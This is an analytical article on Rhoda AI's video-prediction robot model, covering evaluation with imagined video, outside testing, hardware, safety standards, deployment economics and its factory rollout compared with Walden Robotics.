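Cameras are enough for some contact tasks, however. When the developers extracted commands from videos of real demonstrations and replayed them from matching starting positions, the robot succeeded 47 times out of 50, including all ten attempts at pressing the charger. If the charger is always in the same place and equally stiff, the same movement produces the same force, so the robot doesn't need to measure it. In a factory, cardboard from a new supplier may be more or less stiff, and the same movement could then produce a different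 force.

Rhoda's model already receives data on the robot's own position, and resistance from a heavy or stiff object may appear in that data as a joint lagging behind its command. The company could also add touch sensors, but web video has no touch readings to learn from. *VeriTouch* first trained on more than 16,000 recordings that included touch. For jobs that depend on force, Rhoda would face the shortage of robot data it set out to avoid.

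### Watching the model imagine its own work

Rhoda proposes checking for problems before its robot policy runs on hardware. Because the policy plans by predicting video, engineers can feed each predicted clip back into the model and watch a predicted video of an entire job.

Watching the predicted video can reveal a good deal about the robot's plan. If the robot in the video puts a bearing in the recycling, skips the last flap or unpacks the same box twice, the real one will probably try to do the same. Engineers can check many starting scenes this way without breaking anything. A VLA that outputs only motor commands gives them nothing comparable to watch.

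But the engineers aren't watching a test of the plan. During real work, the next image depends on the physical world and on the robot's action $a_k$. During inspection, it comes from the model:

$$\text{real work: } x_{k+1} \sim P_{\text{world}}(\cdot \mid x_{\le k}, a_k) \qquad \text{inspection: } x_{k+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\le k})$$

If a model mistakes a glued flap for a loose one, that error will lead it both to plan a gentle pull and to generate a video in which the pull opens the flap. Post-training probably makes this worse, since the model learns from recordings in which tasks usually succeed.

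Researchers have found the same optimism even in models built to test other policies, which run on separate networks. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that general video generators often overestimate a policy's success, and that reducing this bias for contact failures remains a goal. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline models showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed in reality. On the paper's fitted line, a policy that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91%. The error was largest for the weakest policies, and a policy is likely to be weak in the unfamiliar conditions that an engineer most wants to check.

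*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robot policies fail the same way in seven video-based world models as they do in a simulator or on a real robot. In one example, the policy dropped a cloth in the real run, but in the generated video it reached for the basket. An engineer who saw only the generated video would try to fix the robot's choice of target, when the actual problem was its grip.

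They also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving the basket, that made a policy start failing. In their main simulated test, the world models understated the change in success rate in 95.2% of responses. This is the most damaging result for Rhoda's proposal, because an engineer would use imagined video to find out how far a box can shift before the robot fails, and these models tended to show the robot still succeeding.

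Video models do better at ranking policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model whose estimates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with their real success rates, across 540 evaluations. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for a model trained on a robot's own undirected play. But a high correlation can hide inflated scores, since the points on *DreamTrue*'s line would correlate perfectly. The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* was also given the actions the robots had taken, so the evaluations didn't test how a policy would react to an imagined scene.

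Training on failures helps. *DreamTrue* cut its average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points with further training meant to make the video follow the robot's actions more closely, and *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to its training data for the same reason. Rhoda could train a separate model on its robots' failed attempts and use it to predict the result of each planned movement. The engineers should still watch some of the videos themselves, because *RoboWorld* (2026) found that an AI judge sometimes gave top marks to videos in which almost nothing had moved.

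### A fair outside test

The research group Epoch AI judges that robots cannot yet perform complex industrial tasks reliably enough for widespread commercial use, whichever approach a developer takes. To show that its system is an exception, Rhoda would need an outside party to test it under changing conditions and count the failures.

Good templates for such a test already exist. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at different institutions compare two policies without knowing which is which. They choose their own scenes and tasks, so a developer can't tune its robot to one laboratory's table. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which one physical robot moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. Four policies took turns in random order during the same session, and the operators didn't know which was running. A person also steered the same robot for comparison.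 The best policy was about seven times slower than that person.

*PhAIL* also scores speed and failure together. If an operation ends in a hard failure, such as an item lost outside the workspace, it counts as never finishing, and the average then uses a cap of 240 seconds. Suppose a robot empties 90% of its boxes in two minutes each and ruins the rest. Its average time is

$$0.9 \times 120 + 0.1 \times 240 = 132 \text{ s}$$

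If a person controlling the same arms needs 60 seconds and never fails, the robot's score is 60/132, or about 45%. A company that reported only the boxes its robot finished could claim 50%.

An outside group could test Rhoda's system on the bearing job, with the model frozen before the test begins. Rhoda would know what kinds of change to expect, but not which boxes would be used. The testers would run the ordinary job alongside versions with rotated boxes, an unfamiliar brand of box, crushed corners, a changed order of work and a smudged camera lens. They would also test a VLA trained on the same 11 hours of recordings under the same conditions, since a result for Rhoda alone wouldn't show that video prediction was responsible.

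To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 95% to 85%, testers would need about 140 boxes per condition. Six conditions would take 840 boxes, or 28 hours for each system at two minutes a box. Testers should do extra runs with boxes rotated to several angles, because an average would not show that a robot copes at 20° but fails at 30°. A factory that knew the limit could fit a guide rail. The test with a person should be separate, use a dummy in place of the person, and measure the stopping distance.

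Arkhangelskiy publishes the video and sensor record of every run, and Rhoda's testers should do the same. A manufacturer whose boxes arrive damp could then look for runs with damp boxes and see what the robot did.

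## Rhoda's robots, customers and plans for sale

Rhoda runs its model on industrial arms that it buys from another company and installs on fixed platforms. Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda used these arms for its proofs of concept and planned to ship them to its first production customers. The company is also designing its own two-armed robot on wheels for jobs that a fixed arm can't reach.

### The arms Rhoda buys

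Wooten didn't name the supplier, but it may be Flexiv, whose Rizon arms have seven joints, like the arms he describes. Rhoda AI's June 2026 job advertisement, *Field Deployment Lead*, lists experience with Rizon arms "or comparable industrial robot platforms" as a useful extra.

Rhoda first looked for a humanoid to buy, because it expected to need all the joints. Wooten says that many of the machines it surveyed were too weak and that almost none had the certification required to work in a factory. They also broke down too easily. A factory needs a robot to last three years, he says, and can't have an actuator (the motor unit that drives a joint) burning out every week. Industrial arms already had the strength and the certification. However, they stay in one place, so they can unpack a box that a conveyor brings to them but can't fetch one from across the room.

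### The robot Rhoda is building

Rhoda hasn't launched its robot or announced a name for it. According to Koetsier, the company's website shows only a torso and perhaps part of a head. In June 2026 the company was still advertising for a *VP of Hardware* to take its robots "from concept through volume production".

In the interview that TBPN Digest summarises, Singh said the robot must lift 25 kg throughout a working day, run reliably for three years and have "linear kinematics" that a model can simulate accurately. Simplify also lists a peak load of 40 kg.

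Few wheeled humanoids come close to that strength. Humanoid's *HMND 01 Alpha Wheeled* lists a payload of 15 kg for the London company's 300 kg robot, which runs for four hours on a battery. Robot.com's *Product Specs* lists 4 kg per arm and a three-hour battery for a 90 kg machine. A robot working around the clock would need to swap batteries several times a day or plug in at its workstation.

Three years is also demanding because one failed joint can stop the whole robot. If it had 20 actuators that failed independently, each would need a 99.5% chance of lasting three years for the robot to have a 90% chance of avoiding any actuator failure, since

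$$0.995^{20} \approx 0.90$$

"Linear kinematics" is an odd phrase, because any arm with rotating joints moves its gripper in a nonlinear way. Singh seems to mean that a motor command should always produce nearly the same movement, without much bending or springiness. Suppose each arm holds half of a 25 kg load 0.8 m from its shoulder. The load twists the shoulder joint with a torque of

$$12.5 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 = 98 \text{ N·m}$$

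If the joint's stiffness is 10,000 N·m per radian, a figure chosen for illustration, the joint flexes by 0.0098 radians and the gripper sinks about 8 mm. With an empty box it would hardly sink. Closed boxes look the same on camera whether they are full or empty, so the inverse dynamics model might send the same command for both and miss by several millimetres with one of them. A stiffer arm would reduce the error, but it would be less safe because it would hit a person harder than one that gives on contact.

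### Emergency stops and safety standards

Wooten says a main reason for choosing wheels is that every robot on a factory floor needs an emergency stop. A two-legged robot uses its motors to stay upright, so it can fall on someone when the stop cuts its power, while a robot on a broad wheeled base stays standing. Wooten adds that wheels are faster and more reliable than legs and let the robot carry more weight and larger batteries.

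This advantage depends on a base that stays upright without power, since a self-balancing machine on two wheels would fall too. Rhoda AI's *Senior System Safety Engineer- Robot Stability* (2026), a job ad posted a week after the company's launch, includes work on balance and fall prevention and mentions ISO/TS 25785-1, a specification for robots that actively balance. Rhoda may not have ruled out building such robots.

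Even a robot with four wheels can tip if it brakes too hard. It stays upright only while its deceleration is below

$$a = \frac{g\,x}{h}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $h$ is the height of the robot's centre of mass and $x$ is the horizontal distance from there to the front wheels. Take $h$ as 1 m and $x$ as 0.3 m. The limit is then 2.9 m/s², so a robot moving at 2 m/s, the top speed of both rival machines, needs at least 0.7 m to stop. If the robot weighs 200 kg and holds a 25 kg box 0.8 m in front of its centre, the centre of mass moves forward by 9 cm and the distance grows to almost 1 m. Rhoda could limit the speed of a loaded robot to deal with this.

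Wooten says a robot needs a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that it meets European Union requirements, or certification to a UL standard in the United States. For European deployments, Rhoda AI's *Senior Applications Engineer* also lists the EU Machinery Regulation and several technical standards. Rhoda AI's *Staff Systems Safety- Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists other standards for the company's own robot.

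| Standard | What it covers | Why it matters to Rhoda |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the workstations around them | A certified arm doesn't make the gripper, load and layout safe |
| ISO 13849 | Reliability of safety controls | The emergency stop has to work even if a part fails |
| ISO 13855 | Distance between people and dangerous machinery | The machine has to stop before a person reaches it |
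| ISO/TS 15066 | Robots that share a workspace with people | It limits the force of any contact |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, originally in cars | The robot could overlook a person while every part works as designed |

ISO 13855 shows why Rhoda can't leave safety to the video model. In its basic form, the required distance is

$$S = KT + C$$

where $K$ is a person's walking speed, taken as 1.6 m/s, $T$ is the time from detecting the person to bringing the machine to rest, and $C$ allows for an arm reaching past the sensor. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to brake. If a separate safety sensor detects the person in 0.1 seconds, $KT$ is 0.64 m. If the stop has to wait for the video model, which can take 0.7 seconds to react on Wooten's figures, $KT$ is 1.6 m. For a robot on wheels, its own movement towards the person would add to the distance. Rhoda describes the safety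 of humanoids around people as "genuinely unsolved at this scale" in the collision-avoidance advertisement.

### Why factories come before homes

Wooten says factories will pay far more than households. People argue about whether a home robot should cost $20,000 or $50,000, he told Koetsier, but nobody expects a household to pay $100,000 a year. Staffing one factory workstation over three shifts can cost more than $200,000 or $300,000 a year.

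Factories also have maintenance staff on site. Wooten compares early humanoids to fighter jets, which are impressive but need attention every day. People would soon give up on a television that needed a repairer every week. A factory can also offer a job with limited variations, while a home robot would have to deal with whatever the household left lying around.

Wooten points to 500,000 unfilled jobs in American manufacturing and logistics. These vacancies help explain the demand for robots, but they make the savings harder to estimate. A factory that can't fill a job isn't paying wages for it, so the robot's value there is the extra output, which could be worth more or less than the wages.

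### What a workstation could save

Rhoda hasn't published a price, so any payback calculation needs assumptions. Take a station that runs 24 hours a day, five days a week, with one worker per shift. At $250,000 a year, the middle of Wooten's range, each of its 6,240 hours costs about $40. Assume also that:

- the robot costs $300,000 installed
- maintenance costs $30,000 a year
- the robot needs help seven times a day, as it would with a 1% failure rate and two-minute cycles
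- each intervention stops work for 15 minutes and takes up a worker for that time
- the robot works as fast as a person when it is running

The time the customer needs to recover the price is

$$\text{payback} = \frac{C}{r\,u\,L - M - I}$$

where $C$ is the installed price, $r$ is the robot's speed relative to a worker's, $u$ is the share of the day it is running, $L$ is the staffing cost, $M$ is maintenance and $I$ is the cost of interventions. The seven stops take up 1.75 hours a day, so $u$ is 0.927 and $I$ is about $18,000 a year.

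| Case | Value of work done | Maintenance and interventions | Yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | $232,000 | $48,000 | $184,000 | about 20 months |
| Robot half as fast as a person | $116,000 | $48,000 | $68,000 | about 4.4 years |
| 48 interventions a day | $125,000 | $155,000 | −$30,000 | never |

The robot in the middle row would not pay for itself within its three-year target. The last row uses the highest intervention rate reasonably compatible with Rhoda's 90-minute bearing run, so the company's public evidence doesn't yet rule out a loss. Price matters less than speed and reliability, since a robot that needed help 48 times a day would never pay for itself, even at $150,000.

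### Renting robots

Rhoda could sell complete systems, but it set up its European subsidiary to offer "Robotics as a Service", in which the customer pays to use a robot instead of buying it. Mayfield describes Rhoda as selling work. In his interview with Mayfield, Singh estimated revenue of roughly $100 million a year from 1,000 robots, or about $100,000 per robot.

If that rent covered maintenance and interventions, a customer in the first row of the table would get $232,000 worth of work for $100,000 and pay nothing up front. Rhoda would bear the risk that the robot is slow to repair or wears out early.

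It would also have to pay people to look after the robots. The field deployment advertisement describes monthly or quarterly maintenance visits, an outside service company for hardware repairs and contract operators at each site. The new employee covers the day shift for the first month or two, then hands it over to "the third contract operator". This suggests one operator for each of three shifts even after the robots are running steadily.

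An operator who watched only one robot would cancel out the labour saving. Suppose a robot costs Rhoda $100,000 to build and lasts three years, which works out at about $33,000 a year, and maintenance costs another $30,000 a year. That leaves $37,000 of the annual rent. If operators cost the same as the workers the robots replace, round-the-clock cover costs $250,000 a year, so each operator would have to look after at least seven robots for Rhoda to break even. These figures exclude computing, which could be expensive if each robot needs its own data-centre processor.

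Each new job for the robots also needs engineering. Rhoda AI offers $150,000 to $215,000 a year for a *Robotics Application Engineer* to design grippers and tools for customers' tasks, write the instructions for recording data and post-train the model. Four months' salary would be $50,000 to $72,000, more than half of one robot's annual rent. That cost is easy to justify if the customer puts 20 robots on the same job.

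### Licensing the model

Rhoda AI plans to license FutureVision to robot makers, which could build the model into their machines. Rhoda would then earn money without manufacturing the robots itself. Singh also described a service for customers who want to connect robots they already own, such as arms from the German manufacturer KUKA, to Rhoda's model.

Besides connecting an arm and typing an instruction, such a customer would need cameras, suitable grippers, recordings for the arm and for each task, and a fast connection to a computer that could run the model.

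By June 2026 Rhoda was hiring someone to run this business. Rhoda AI's *Product Manager, Rhoda Platform* (2026) mentions the company's "first partners" without naming them, and says much of the job is deciding what Rhoda owns and what its partners own.

That will be a difficult decision because Rhoda also plans to compete with some of the companies it wants as partners. The product manager is supposed to study partners' hardware, working conditions and customers. A maker of wheeled humanoids might hesitate to share this information with a company building its own, and could also worry that Rhoda would keep the best version of the model for itself. Makers of fixed arms have less to fear, since Rhoda buys such arms and has shown no sign of wanting to make them.

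Rhoda's reasons for building a robot also make the model harder to license. According to TBPN Digest, Singh compares the company's approach to Apple's integration of hardware and operating system, and says springy mechanical systems are harder to model. FutureVision will work less well on many partners' robots if it needs unusually stiff hardware. If it works well on all of them, Rhoda has less need for its own robot, except that it can't buy a strong mobile one. Singh and Wooten both say they would rather buy hardware than build it when a suitable product exists, so Rhoda might drop its own robot if a partner made a good enough one. However, Singh also told Mayfield that complete systems tend to be bigger businesses than components.

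### What early deployments could teach the model

Sandesh Patnam of Premji Invest expects the data flywheel to give the first company to deploy at scale "a compounding advantage" in recording rare events. If one box in 10,000 had a fault that the robot had never seen, a single station processing 720 boxes a day would receive one about every two weeks, and 1,000 stations would receive 72 a day. Ten hours of laboratory recordings would probably include no such boxes.

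The volume of data would grow quickly. In one year, two robots working 6,240 hours each would record more than the 10,000 hours used to pretrain π0. Rhoda AI's *Senior Fleet Software Engineer* (2026) describes software that will send robot data to the cloud for model training and other purposes.

But most of those hours would show a robot repeating tasks it can already do. The valuable parts are the failures and corrections, though video of a damaged bearing box may do little to help the model fold clothes. Customers may also refuse to let Rhoda use video of their factories to improve a product it sells to their competitors. Rhoda hasn't published its terms for using customers' video.

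Retraining also creates a safety problem. Rhoda AI's *Senior System Engineer- AI Safety* (2026) describes a job that includes assessing whether updates have made safety-critical behaviour worse. A company that updates its model every week would have to repeat that assessment each time, unless separate controls keep people safe whatever the model does.

Patnam's argument also fits poorly with Rhoda's original case for web video. If robots need millions of hours of factory recordings to handle rare events, then robot data matters a great deal, and a VLA developer with more robots at work than Rhoda could have an advantage.

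### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Rhoda has not publicly named a customer, announced a production deployment or launched its own robot. Wooten told Koetsier that systems would be "shipping into production this year", but no public evidence confirms that they have.

Rhoda AI's *Field Deployment Lead* (2026), a copy of the Munich job advertisement dated 24 July, says that the first industrial deployments will be in the field by the fourth quarter of 2026. The June copy places the first production ramp in Wolfsburg, Germany, where Volkswagen is based. SiliconANGLE had reported tests with an automotive company in March, and Jens Wiese, a Rhoda investor, is a former Volkswagen executive. The customer could therefore be Volkswagen, but many of its suppliers also work in and around the city.

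Mayfield wrote in March that Rhoda's two-minute evaluation was "not a lab result. That's production." But in July, Rhoda itself described its first industrial deployments as still to come.

Two August advertisements are harder to interpret. The one for fleet software mentions a "growing fleet of deployed robots", and Rhoda AI's *Fleet Response Engineer* (2026) describes a job handling faults on robots at customer sites and in internal testing. These could equally be production robots or trial systems. Rhoda's sales process starts with a proof of principle and a proof of concept, and a robot may spend weeks at a customer's site during the proof of concept. If the customer places an order, the system has to pass one acceptance test before delivery and another on site before regular use. Rhoda hasn't said how many customers have reached each stage.

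The fourth quarter runs until 31 December, so Rhoda hasn't yet missed its target. It could also have met the target without saying so, since manufacturers often ask suppliers for confidentiality.

### Walden Robotics at Toyota

Walden Robotics, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has reported more about its factory work. It spun out of the Toyota Research Institute in January 2026, and its robots have worked in production at a Toyota plant in North America since February, according to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*. They load and unload car parts, clean machinery and gather parts into kits for assembly. One works eight-hour shifts alongside people.

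Walden chose the same general design as Rhoda, a humanoid upper body on wheels, for similar reasons. Russ Tedrake, Walden's chief executive, says factory workers don't want legged robots yet. The Next Web reports that wheeled robots can carry more computing power and can slow and stop more easily around people, which helps them meet existing safety rules.

Rhoda has published a cycle time and long videos of its robots at work, but has not named a customer. Walden has a named customer (Toyota), a starting month and a list of jobs, but The Next Web gives no success rate, speed or number of interventions. Toyota is an unusual customer because Walden came out of its research institute and Toyota co-led Walden's $300 million funding round. Toyota might keep using the robots to protect its investment even if they cost more than they saved.

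An eight-hour shift is also only a third of the daily running time Wooten assumes in his economics. In the payback example, a robot that worked one shift instead of three would take about seven years to pay for itself if maintenance still cost $30,000 a year. Tedrake himself says that "success is not assured" and that companies must consider the unit economics, meaning what each robot earns and costs.
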